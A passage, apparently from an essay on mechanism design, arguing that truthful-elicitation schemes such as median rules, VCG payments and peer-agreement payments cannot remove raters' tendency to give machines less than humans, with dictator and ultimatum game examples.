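Suppose the three raters report how many dollars out of $10 they would give a partner. With a human partner, they would give $2, $5 and $6, so the median is $5. If each would give a machine $2 less, they will truthfully report $0, $3 and $4, and the median will be $3. No rater can gain by lying under a median rule, but the median still falls because all three truthfully report that they would give a machine less.

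The other mechanisms have the same limit. VCG payments encourage people to report how little they care about the machine's money. Paying raters for agreeing with each other will reward an attitude that most of them share. Reweighting raters by how well they predict customers' treatment of a bot would make matters worse, because the rater who best anticipates the machine penalty would have the most influence.

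Removing strategic feedback can even increase the error. In the earlier ultimatum example, the person tolerated low offers more from a computer than from a human, but also wanted to teach the computer. These two effects happened to cancel out, so the estimate was right for human proposers. If a mechanism got this person to report exactly how much they mind a computer's low offer, the estimate would be accurate for computers but too low for human proposers.
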